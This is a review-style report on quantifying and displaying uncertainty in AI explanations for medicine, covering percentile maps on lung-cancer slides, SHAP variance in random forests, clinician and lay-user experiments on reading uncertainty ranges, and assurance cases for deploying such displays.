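### Percentile maps on lung-cancer slides

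*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) quantifies uncertainty in the explanation. Its percentile maps work like those for the grid classifier, but score the pixels of an image instead of points on a waveform.

Bykov and colleagues suggest that a pathologist could start with a low percentile, which keeps only what is relevant in nearly all the sampled networks, to find the most reliable evidence. A high percentile could then help the pathologist avoid missing a small tumour.

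The researchers tested the maps on 22,302 image patches from 200 lung-cancer cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A network trained to separate cancer from other tissue classified 87% of the test patches correctly. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells on some of the images, and the researchers scored each map on how well it ranked the marked cells above the rest of the image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

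| Map | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single map from the standard network | 0.653 |
| Average of the sampled maps | 0.664 |
| 5th percentile | 0.614 |
| 50th percentile | 0.682 |
| 95th percentile | 0.718 |
| 99th percentile | 0.720 |

Comparing the maps with experts' annotations gives stronger evidence than checking whether they look sensible. The results support using high percentiles to find cancer cells. But every test image contained cancer, so the test cannot show how much healthy tissue a 95th-percentile map would highlight in a patient without cancer. Screening would require that information, because most of the images would show only healthy tissue.

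The evidence for using the low percentile to find the most reliable areas is weaker. On the slides, that map scored below the standard one. Its main support comes from images of handwritten digits on random backgrounds, where almost all of its positive relevance usually fell on the digit. But with networks sampled by the Laplace approximation, the average share of relevance on the digit was 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.41. For a score between 0 and 1, a spread that large is possible only if nearly every image scored either 1 or 0. The map must therefore have failed completely on roughly a fifth of the images, perhaps because disagreement between the networks left no positive relevance. A pathologist would need a way to tell such a map from one that shows healthy tissue.

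Bykov and colleagues expect the combined maps to make diagnosis faster and safer, but no pathologist used them in the study. They also did not check whether the maps differed more when the network was wrong. For the slides, they sampled networks by randomly switching off parts of a single trained network, so the maps probably leave out many of the differences that separate training runs would have revealed.

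### Splitting the spread of SHAP scores

Many clinical risk scores use tables of measurements instead of images. *UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2026) studies SHAP scores for random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. The fast version of SHAP for trees does not sample random combinations of inputs, so most of the spread in the scores should come from differences between the trees.

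UbiQTree gives the trees random weights that favour the more accurate ones, draws a smaller forest according to those weights, and computes SHAP scores for every tree in it. After repeating this 20 to 50 times, it separates the variation into:

- the average variance between trees within a forest, which Dubey and colleagues call aleatoric, a term for noise in the data;
- the variance between the average scores of different forests, which they call epistemic, a term for limited knowledge;
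- a covariance term for the overlap between them.

The word "aleatoric" is misleading here. Trees in a forest differ because each is trained on a different random sample of patients and inputs. That variation does not measure the error in a laboratory reading, so a hospital could not use it to decide whether to repeat a blood test.

The epistemic part depends heavily on a setting, α, which controls how much the random weights vary. If V is the variance between the trees, the variance between the forests' average scores is roughly:

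V ÷ (α + 1)

Raising α from 0.5 to 5 would therefore cut the variance to about a quarter and halve the displayed range, even with the same patients and trees. Dubey and colleagues used 0.5, 1.0 and 0.7 for their three datasets, so the widths of the ranges are not directly comparable across datasets.

The datasets covered length of hospital stay, ovarian cancer risk and breast cancer survival. In all three, the largest SHAP scores tended to have the widest spread. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.89 for hospital stays, 0.17 to 0.52 for ovarian cancer and 0.79 for breast cancer. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the explanations are least reliable for the inputs that matter most to the models.

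Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If every score varied by 10% of its size, an input with a score of 0.30 would have a spread of 0.03, and one with a score of 0.03 would have a spread of 0.003. Score and spread would correlate perfectly even though both inputs were equally stable in relative terms. Changes of sign are better evidence because they alter what a clinician would conclude. The top three inputs scored 96% to 98% on the paper's measure of sign stability for breast cancer, but only 47% to 73% for medium-length hospital stays.

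Dubey and colleagues compared the smaller forests only with one another. They did not retrain on other patients, show the intervals to clinicians or test them against known attributions. For ovarian cancer, they measured the predictive performance of one forest and explained a different one.

The hospital-stay results also contain a likely flaw, which a developer could notice from an ordinary list of attributions but not from any interval. The most influential inputs were the numbers of ward transfers, clinical notes and flags for possible discharge. The paper's description suggests that the records count these events over the whole admission. If so, longer stays produce more notes, and a model that relies on these counts would be of little use on the day a patient arrives.

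### What clinicians do with uncertainty and explanations

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, use explanations to show why a prediction is uncertain. They train a second network to reconstruct the patient's data from the classifier's internal summary, on the assumption that unfamiliar data are harder to reconstruct. Each input's contribution to the uncertainty is:

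reconstruction error × the input's share of the total attribution

The inputs' contributions add up to an uncertainty score for the whole prediction. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer with an uncertainty score of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the input "smoker". An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and that the amount the patient smoked was needed. This breakdown is useful for deciding what to ask next, but it describes uncertainty in the prediction and gives no interval for the contributions themselves.

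Wang and colleagues then showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a predicted cell type and an uncertainty score. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to those six.

Wang and colleagues describe this as over-reliance and conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough. The conclusion is reasonable, but the 12 responses do not show that experts ignored warnings. Three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so experts had reason to trust them. The experts also never classified the images without the model, so some might have made the same mistakes unaided. With so few responses, the 95% range for the 40% agreement rate is roughly 25% to 58%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the same five people answered every question.

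Next, the experts saw which parts of the image had contributed to the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low scores. In four of those 15 responses, experts became more confident in the wrong answer, explaining that the highlighted areas matched their own doubts about the image. An explanation that agrees with a clinician's reasoning can evidently make a wrong prediction more convincing.

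A larger experiment tested explanations that did not show uncertainty. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned clinicians from 13 American states to see a model's diagnoses with or without image-based explanations. Some of the models were deliberately biased. According to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2023), accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the fall.

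The explanations for the biased models showed the bias plainly. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the evidence they needed to reject the predictions, but their accuracy still did not recover.

An interval would probably not have helped them. A biased model can use the wrong evidence consistently, and if the bias comes from the training data, other models trained on the same records are likely to share it. The interval around the attribution for bone density would then be narrow, which might make the attribution look more trustworthy.

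Explanations do not always add much, even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

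Clinicians may nevertheless like explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype heart-failure alarm, and most preferred SHAP to two other methods because its chart was easy to read. But their preference doesn't show whether explanations improve decisions. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists with heatmaps were more accurate overall than those without, but overruled the model's errors less often. None of these studies showed clinicians an uncertainty interval on an attribution, and the closest experiments used lay readers.

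### What the CLIX-M checklist asks for

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) proposes 14 items that researchers should report when they evaluate explanations in clinical software. It is a provisional guide for developers and reviewers, not a medical-device rule.

Under item 6, developers should quantify, report and discuss the confidence of the explanations. Brankovic and colleagues recommend repeatedly sampling the patients, for example 70% at a time, and recomputing which inputs matter most. They also recommend training the model repeatedly with different random seeds and subsets of the data. The checklist describes repeated training as more robust, which makes sense because equally accurate models can rank the same inputs differently.

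As the checklist describes them, both procedures produce intervals for global importance, which is an input's average influence over many patients. A nurse responding to an alarm needs an explanation for one patient. Lactate's average importance across the hospital could have a narrow interval while its importance for that patient is very uncertain. Developers can compute patient-level intervals from the same retrained models, and they would need to do so for a clinical display.

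The checklist has separate items for whether explanations are correct and whether they are consistent. These items matter because a stable explanation can still be wrong. To check correctness, developers need to compare explanations with a known answer where one exists, as in the lung-cancer test. To check consistency, they should see whether different explanation methods agree on the important inputs and on the direction of each input's effect for individual patients. The checklist sets no minimum for any item, so a developer could satisfy item 6 by reporting a very wide interval.

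Brankovic and colleagues also advise that dashboards show only inputs that are highly relevant and that clinicians can act on. They give length of stay as an example of a less useful input, because it may predict deterioration but a doctor cannot change it. Leaving out such inputs keeps the screen simple but can conceal the real reason for an alarm. If length of stay contributed 0.25 to a patient's risk and lactate 0.05, a display that showed only lactate would misrepresent the model, even if the interval around the 0.05 were accurate. A short note that other inputs contributed most of the score would avoid this.

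### The case for validating the model instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods cannot support decisions about individual patients. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model detected pneumonia there or something irrelevant. Doctors then tend to assume that the model used the same evidence they would have. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough testing of the model, including on patients from other hospitals, and oppose requiring explanations. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also caution against requiring post-hoc explanations of black-box models.

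Intervals address only a small part of this objection. If 100 sampled networks all highlight the same part of the lung, the doctor learns that the location is stable but not what the networks detected there. If the networks disagree, the doctor has a good reason to ignore the heatmap, which is useful, but then has no explanation.

The evidence for COMPOSER also supports the sceptics, because no method for putting intervals on clinical explanations has anything comparable. COMPOSER's developers tested it at a second hospital system, ran it silently while physicians reviewed its output, and then measured deaths.

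Still, validation measures a model's performance across many patients, while a nurse has to act on one alarm. About four in five of COMPOSER's alarms were false by the definition used in testing, although roughly half of these were for patients with a suspected infection or another serious problem. Giving reasons for each alarm could plausibly help a nurse decide which ones to pursue, but this has not been tested. A study could measure the benefit by randomly removing the reasons from some alarms.

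### The case for a model that needs no explainer

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a different objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere, because if it did, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. She concluded that developers should build models that people can read directly, such as short scoring systems, which she argued are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful measurements. She added that if many different models fit the data equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect, one of them may be simple.

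The intervals from BayesLIME and similar methods do not resolve this objection, because they narrow with more queries even when the straight-line approximation describes the model badly.

A readable model needs no explainer, so its explanations have no sampling noise, but its point values can still be uncertain. Suppose two scoring systems predict sepsis equally well. One gives three points for high lactate and one for a fast heart rate, and the other reverses them. A clinician can read either system exactly, but the choice between them is partly arbitrary. An interval showing how the lactate points vary across many equally good scoring systems would reveal this. Rudin's proposal therefore removes the need for intervals that measure an explainer's error, but not for those that measure model uncertainty.

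It is harder to tell whether a readable model would perform well enough. Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with a standard neural network, a commercial sepsis score and boosted trees that used six vital signs. They did not report results for a short scoring system built from the same inputs, so their results do not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using one. Readable models are more difficult to build for images because a single pixel has no clinical meaning, but *The Allure of Simplicity* cites an interpretable deep-learning model for breast masses on mammograms, developed by a team that included Rudin.

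### The defenders' reply

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some of the criticisms but argue that explanations remain important for how people and machines work together. They add that explanations help guard against a loss of human control, which clinical validation alone cannot prevent.

The reply is strongest where validation data and real use differ. A hospital might change its laboratory equipment or start treating different patients, and the model's reasons could look wrong before enough patients had been harmed to affect its accuracy figures. The reply is weaker if it depends on bedside staff to notice faulty reasons, because clinicians' accuracy in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did not recover even when those reasons were visible.

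Developers and safety teams are better placed to do this work. They can compare explanations from hundreds of patients and have time to ask why a model counts clinical notes or uses bone density. Ghassemi also supports this use. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

Intervals are more clearly useful in an audit than in an alarm. If a suspicious reason appears in only some of the retrained models, developers may be able to choose one that does not rely on it and test that model on new patients. If the reason appears in all of them with a narrow range, retraining on the same records is unlikely to remove it, and developers will need to change the inputs or collect different data.

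## Experiments on how people read uncertain explanations

Developers can calculate the range over which an attribution varies, but the safety of a display also depends on how a nurse or grid operator interprets that range. Nobody in the BayesLIME or clinician studies saw such a range. The most direct evidence comes from *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), an experiment in which members of the public rated wine with the help of a model whose attributions were partly uncertain.

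### Rating wine from uncertain measurements

Participants acted as quality inspectors at a winery. For each wine, they saw five chemical measurements and the model's estimate of quality, from 0 to 100. They gave their own estimate and accepted the wine if that estimate was above 50. Two of the measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint, had a stated margin of error, so the experiment concerned input uncertainty. The software recomputed the attributions for many possible readings.

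Wang and colleagues compared five displays:

- the model's score with no attributions;
- ordinary LIME attributions;
- LIME attributions with a ± figure giving a 90% range;
- "suppressed" attributions, which give less weight to uncertain inputs;
- suppressed attributions with their own, smaller ± figures.

Each person used two of the displays, each for 15 wines. The researchers analysed data from 131 of the 147 people who passed a quiz about the task and finished the task.

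Suppression changes the attributions themselves. When LIME fits its weighted sum, the suppressed version adds a penalty for relying on noisy inputs:

penalty = λ × the sum of (σ × w)² over all inputs

Here w is an input's weight, σ is the standard deviation of its measurement error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With only one input, the penalty multiplies the attribution by S ÷ (S + λσ²), where S is the sum of the input's squared values across LIME's altered copies, weighted by proximity. If λσ² equals S, an attribution of 0.30 falls to 0.15. With several inputs, part of the attribution lost to the penalty moves to the inputs that are measured exactly. For one wine, the attribution for alcohol fell from 2.5 to 1.3, while the one for sulphites rose from 0.9 to 1.4.

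Adding ± figures to ordinary attributions slowed people down, from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds per wine, without improving their decisions. People made 12.0 correct decisions out of 15 with the figures and 12.6 without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their trust in the system and their confidence did not change significantly either.

Suppression worked better, raising average trust from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree", and correct decisions to 13.9. When the display also included the smaller ± figures, trust was 1.87 and people were no slower than with ordinary attributions. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend showing the uncertainty of attributions once suppression has made it small.

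### Trust in a system that was never wrong

The model's score was on the correct side of 50 for every wine in the experiment, so anyone who copied its verdict would have made all 15 decisions correctly. Any display that led people to follow the model more closely would therefore have improved their results, whether or not they understood the explanation. Suppression also changed the total score on the screen, and three people in a smaller interview study moved their estimates further above 50 when the suppressed score was higher.

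Wang and colleagues deliberately left out wrong predictions, partly because people need feedback over many trials to learn when a system fails. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people were right to trust the system more. The researchers expect that suppressed explanations would also lead people to trust wrong predictions.

Suppression is also less faithful to the model, because the penalty changes the explanation but not the model. Suppose a noisy lactate reading adds 0.30 to a patient's predicted sepsis risk and the screen shows 0.15. The display hides half of the model's dependence on a measurement that may well be wrong. A nurse who saw the full figure might have repeated the blood test. Wang and colleagues accept that some users could be misled about which inputs affect the model, and they advise showing the original attributions as the main explanation. They also tried adding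 the penalty during training, which avoids the mismatch but is possible only for whoever trains the model.

The results may not apply to model uncertainty. Participants could see why the attribution for alcohol was uncertain, because the alcohol reading on the same screen had a margin of error. If the attribution's range comes from differences between equally accurate models, a nurse has no uncertain measurement to check, and a second blood test would not narrow the range.

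### What the interviewees did with the ranges

In the interview study, 12 people from a university talked through their decisions as they used the displays. They used the ranges in very different ways.

One interviewee used a range to reach the answer she already believed. Her wine had a low level of vinegar taint, which the background notes described as good for quality, but the model gave that level an attribution of −0.1, with a range of ±1.0. She decided the attribution ought to be positive and raised her estimate of the wine's quality by 1. This moved the attribution to the top of its 90% range, which the true value should exceed only about 5% of the time. She also felt the range had made her estimate more accurate. Someone with the opposite belief could have used the same range to lower the estimate by as much.

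Two others used only the unfavourable end of the range, to be safe, while another used the favourable end to accept a borderline wine. All of them treated a range as a set of values to pick from. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021), a review of research on uncertainty displays, suggests a possible reason. Some studies found that people assume all values in a range are about equally likely, although others found that they expect the middle to be more likely.

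The ±1.9 range for the total score already included the ranges for the attributions, but another interviewee thought they were additional and widened his own estimate accordingly. Independent errors combine through their squares, so attribution ranges of ±1.5 and ±1.2 would give a total range of ±√(1.5² + 1.2²), or about ±1.9.

The ranges also helped the interviewee who raised her estimate. She had thought the ±1.9 was a random guess, and the ranges for the attributions helped her see where it came from. In the main experiment, people's reactions depended partly on how well they tolerated uncertainty in general. When the display included ± figures on ordinary attributions, the more tolerant participants gave scores about 2.1 points from the model's, compared with 3.6 for the less tolerant. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that two nurses could respond differently to the same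 range.

### Five likely misreadings

The interviews and research on other displays point to five ways people could misread a Bayesian explanation. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Misreading | Evidence from explanations | Evidence from other displays |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow range proves that the explanation is right | Not tested directly | Not tested directly |
| An uncertain explanation means an uncertain prediction | Seen in interviews, but no average effect in the wine experiment | Not tested directly |
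| Variation between models is variation between patients | Not tested | A similar confusion in large experiments |
| A wide range means that the input does not matter | One interviewee | Not tested directly |
| A range allows the reader to choose a value | Several interviewees | Indirect, from assumptions about values within a range |

The closest evidence on how people read narrow ranges comes from a study of explanations that gave no range. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 members of the public to judge statements about models that predict the risk of chronic disease. Some statements could be checked against the explanation, and others went beyond it. For example, a chart of how important each input is does not show whether a higher insulin level raises or lowers the risk. Participants understood such charts better than most other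 types of explanation but were also more likely to read too much into them, and those who did so tended to be overconfident. The explanations matched the models exactly, so inaccurate explanations cannot account for the errors. A narrow range could plausibly add to this overconfidence.

In the wine experiment, the same measurement errors affected both the attributions and the score, so the interviewee's mistake was to count those errors twice. With model uncertainty, the mistake could be worse. The three hypothetical sepsis models give lactate different attributions but predict the same risk, so a nurse who took the alarm less seriously because of the wide range of attributions would be doubting a prediction that all three models make.

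**Wide ranges.** An interviewee in the wine study said he would leave alcohol out of his decision because its attribution was so uncertain. A nurse who did this with lactate would ignore it even though it raises this patient's risk in all three models. Even a range that includes zero does not show that an input is unimportant. If half the models gave lactate an attribution of +0.30 and the other half −0.30, lactate would have a large effect in every model, and only its direction would be in doubt.

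### Confusing an average with individual cases

The remaining misreading, mistaking variation between models for variation between patients, resembles a well-documented problem with error bars. Error bars can show either how precisely a study measured an average or how much individual cases differ from it. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested how this choice affects readers.

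They asked people recruited online to imagine a contest to slide a boulder across ice, against an equally skilled opponent. Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Some participants saw a 95% range for the average of 1,000 slides, and others saw a 95% range for individual slides:

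average: 1.96 × 15.3 ÷ √1,000 = about 0.95 metres either side

individual slides: 1.96 × 15.3 = about 30 metres either side

The analysis covered 1,743 responses. When the caption described only the range on the chart, people who saw the range for the average put their chance of winning with the special boulder at 86%, while those who saw the range for individual slides put it at 67%. The first group was willing to pay 80 of the game's dollars for the boulder, and the second group 50. A fair price was 17.5, because the boulder added 7 percentage points to the chance of winning the prize of 250. Captions that described both ranges narrowed the gap in what people would pay to 72 dollars against 54.

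In a second experiment, the 1,830 participants included in the analysis also predicted how 100 slides would turn out. When the difference between the boulders was small, participants shown the range for the average expected a standard deviation of about 11 metres, well below the true 15.3. Those shown the range for individual slides expected about 17.5.

Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) ran three follow-up randomized experiments, reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, and found that even experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. Clinical training may therefore not prevent the mistake.

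The same confusion could arise with the CLIX-M checklist's intervals for an input's average importance. Suppose developers retrain a sepsis model many times and find that the average attribution for lactate always lies between 0.19 and 0.21. A reader may conclude that lactate adds about 0.20 to every patient's risk, even if it adds 0.02 for one patient and 0.45 for another. Conversely, if a range of 0.10 to 0.30 shows how much several models' attributions differ for one patient's alarm, a nurse may think it means that lactate matters more for some patients than for others. No experiment has tested for either mistake with explanations. The boulder experiments give more reason to expect the first, because they tested how people read a range for an average.

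### Failing to notice the uncertainty

People who misread a range in any of these ways still know that it shows uncertainty. In several experiments that Joslyn and Savelli review, many people did not know this and took the display to show some definite quantity, a mistake known as the deterministic construal error.

In one of their own studies, a weather forecast gave the most likely daytime high and night-time low, each with a bracket showing an 80% range. A prominent key explained the numbers, but 36% of participants still mistook the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. This error affected decisions such as whether to issue a freeze warning.

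The researchers then tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a reversed bracket and a key inside the forecast, but people made the error at about the same rate. Some people also misread a version with a single temperature and a ± figure, even though they had to do arithmetic to get the wrong answer. Only plain text nearly solved the problem, with 94% of participants identifying the forecast temperatures correctly.

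Joslyn and Savelli suggest that people choose the simpler reading without realizing there is another, especially if they have often seen similar displays of definite quantities. Professionals make the error too. In one study, a third of weather forecasters thought a deeper colour on a map meant more rain, when it meant a higher probability of rain.

Hospital displays may be particularly prone to this error. Laboratory reports often print the normal range next to a patient's result, so a clinician could easily mistake "0.10 to 0.30" beside lactate for a normal range. The percentile maps for power-grid waveforms and lung-cancer slides could cause a similar problem. Their colours can show how strongly a region counts as evidence, how many of the sampled networks agree about it, or a mixture of the two, but an operator may read them only as strength of evidence.

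The wine experiment could not show how common this error would be, because Wang and colleagues taught participants what the ± figures meant and excluded responses from people who failed too many comprehension questions. Joslyn and Savelli note that most studies have this limitation, because they tell people in advance that the display shows uncertainty. To detect the error, researchers need to ask people what a display means before explaining it.

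Uncertainty information can still be useful. Joslyn and Savelli also report that people made better decisions with numerical probabilities than with single-value forecasts, and trusted the forecasts more, regardless of education. The 80% temperature range also helped people decide when to issue a freeze warning, and it worked as well in text as in a bracket. On a hospital screen, a sentence such as "lactate raised the risk in all three models" may be safer than a bracket, though this wording would need its own test.

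### Showing examples instead of a range

Hypothetical outcome plots show uncertainty as an animation, with each frame showing one possible result. In the second boulder experiment, each frame showed one slide of each boulder, at 2.5 frames a second. When the special boulder's advantage was small, people who watched the animation were willing to pay 49 dollars for it, while those who saw the range for the average were willing to pay 88. The static range for individual slides did about as well as the animation, at 52 dollars. An earlier study had found that people made more accurate judgments with animations, but Hofman and colleagues suspect that an easier first question in their own experiment helped everyone avoid a basic error.

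An animated explanation could show the attributions from a different model in each frame. In the sepsis example, lactate would have the longest bar in model A's frame, heart rate would have the longest in model B's, and the two would be equal in model C's. Because the scores always sum to 0.40, the nurse would see one bar grow as the other shrinks. Separate ranges for lactate and heart rate don't show this relationship.

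Animations take time, however, and a nurse who watched for ten seconds would see only 25 frames. If lactate ranked first in half of all the models, its share of first places in those 25 frames would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the nurse could easily see it ranked first in 40% or 60% of them. Engineers reviewing a model before release could watch for longer or count the frames in which lactate ranked first.

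The audience also matters for static charts. Wang and colleagues planned to use violin plots, which show the whole distribution as a shape that is wider where values are more likely. Many people in an online pilot could not learn to read them, so the main experiment used ± figures instead. But in other pilot studies, people who had passed a graph-reading test trusted the system more with violin plots than with ordinary bars. As in the main experiment, this result does not show that their trust was justified.

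### Letting a second model disagree

The most encouraging evidence comes from displays that replace the range with an argument from another model. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this in *Dissenting Explanations* with hotel reviews, some genuine and some written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants judged 20 reviews with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them.

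The analysis covered 178 people in four groups of about 45. The first group saw only the model's verdict. The second also saw the words that supported it, found with LIME. The third saw everything the second group saw, plus a second model's opposite verdict and the words supporting it. The fourth saw the words for and against the verdict, according to the first model alone.

The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the eight wrong verdicts that participants accepted. Over-reliance was significantly lower with the dissenting explanation than with the supporting explanation alone. It was also lower than in the group that saw both sides from a single model, so the effect did not come only from seeing more highlighted words. A supporting explanation alone did not increase over-reliance compared with the bare verdict, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

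Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that people had not simply become more sceptical of everything, since that would have lowered their accuracy. But accuracy did not clearly improve either, so people probably rejected more correct verdicts as well as more wrong ones. Rejecting one more of each would leave a person's score unchanged, but with a sepsis alarm it could be harmful, because ignoring a true alarm can be much worse than responding to a false one.

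The choice of reviews also favoured the second model. All 20 came from the roughly 10% of test reviews on which the two models disagreed. Each review had only two possible labels, so the second model was right whenever the first was wrong, which was 40% of the time. A second model that was rarely right when it disagreed would be less useful, and people might learn to ignore it.

By definition, a dissenting explanation must also come with a different prediction. The three sepsis models all make the same prediction, so none of them provides a dissenting explanation. Developers could still show model B's attributions next to model A's, but we can't tell from this experiment how people would react to two explanations of the same answer.

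### Warnings and trust

Two recent studies tested whether information about a model's weaknesses improves trust calibration, which is how closely people's trust matches the model's reliability. Both studies dealt with the reliability of predictions, and neither showed people ranges around attributions.

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 196 people recruited online. One group saw only accuracy figures for models that read handwritten digits. The other group also saw examples of individual digits and maps of a whole dataset, with colours marking where a model was uncertain or easy to fool. When this second group compared two models with the same accuracy figures, they trusted the less certain one less. They gave it an average rating of 3.51, compared with 2.91 for the other model, on a six-point scale where a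 lower number means more trust.

People evidently noticed the difference in uncertainty. But they only rated the models and did not use them to make decisions, so the study does not show whether they would have rejected the predictions that should be rejected. They were no more satisfied with the maps than with the accuracy figures. Newen and colleagues describe higher mistrust of the maps as statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some participants found the maps' background colours confusing.

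Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used a more realistic medical task. They showed 15 images of skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. Each image came with a melanoma score, a map of the pixels that influenced that score, and a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the training data. Each participant received one of five introductions to the system. For each image, they rated their trust in the prediction and estimated how accurate it was. The researchers compared these answers with measures of the system's performance.

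Only one introduction had much effect on calibration. It warned people that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change both the prediction and the explanation. Compared with an introduction that contained no examples, it made a significant difference in three of six analyses of trust and four of six analyses of estimated accuracy. Even this effect was small. On average, the introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how well people's trust matched performance, while the set of images people happened to see explained about 31%. A warning about unstable explanations therefore seems worth including in training, but it is unlikely to prevent over-reliance on its own.

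Ventura and colleagues also expected calibration to improve as people worked through the images, but found no evidence that it did. Participants did not see the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to learn when the system was wrong. Clinicians often find out later whether a patient had sepsis, which could help them judge future alarms. But they would not find out whether an attribution was right or its range too narrow.

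## A safety argument for showing uncertain explanations

Nurses would rarely find out whether the range beside a sepsis alarm was too narrow, so a hospital would have to check the range's width before displaying it. The nuclear and aerospace industries organize such checks with an assurance case, also called a safety case. A hypothetical assurance case for adding ranges to a sepsis alarm shows how much evidence the hospital would need.

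### How an assurance case works

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three components of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a trusted fact, such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

For example, a hospital might claim that its nurses understand a new display. The evidence could be that 94 of 100 nurses answered questions about it correctly. The argument would be that those nurses had the same training as other staff and saw the display as it will appear on the ward.

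A defeater is a reason why the claim might be false despite the evidence. In this example, the hospital might also employ temporary nurses who never had the training. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example that unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. They reviewed 46 papers and concluded that safety teams document defeaters poorly. They propose a standard card for each defeater, recording who raised it, where it applies, what should prompt a new review and what risk remains. So far they have tried the cards in two case studies but have not done a user study.

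Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They stress that a safety case should begin with a system's design and continue until its retirement. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They also criticize a published safety case for advanced AI that attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no argument connecting them. A hospital would make the same mistake if it filed a coverage figure of 95% as proof that a display was safe.

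A well-written document can also hide that the person approving it doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say this risk is growing because teams work under time pressure and use AI to write documents. They suggest testing whether decision-makers can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed such tests but have not yet given them to anyone. For example, an assessor could ask a hospital's safety officer what would happen to the ranges if the software ran four times as many queries.

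### A pattern for interpretability

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable outline for arguing that a model is interpretable enough for a particular use. Developers fill in the model and its setting, then support three claims:

- **Right method:** the method gives the type of explanation that people need and is faithful enough to the model.
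- **Right context:** explanations reach the right audience, in the right setting and at the right time.
- **Right format:** the audience can understand them.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that detects eye disease. One neural network turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Clinicians normally work in the same two steps, so they can inspect the map before they consider the diagnosis.

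The evidence in this example is the system's structure and the map. Ward and Habli do not cite a test of whether clinicians caught more errors with the map, so the claim about format depends on the format's similarity to normal practice. The networks also remain unexplained, so a clinician could not see why the system reached a wrong diagnosis from a correct map.

The pattern has no separate claim about uncertainty, but Ward and Habli mention that even highly faithful post-hoc explanations can mislead because they do not capture causes, because several different explanations may fit the model equally well, and because a small change in the input can greatly alter the explanation. An interval could reveal this sensitivity to the input if the software computed the interval by varying the measurements. It would reveal competing explanations only if it included them, and it would not identify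 causes.

### Explanations as evidence for a ventilator model

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents a partial safety argument for a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early can require urgent reinsertion, and removing it too late prolongs the risk of pneumonia. The study worked from stored records, and no hospital had used the model.

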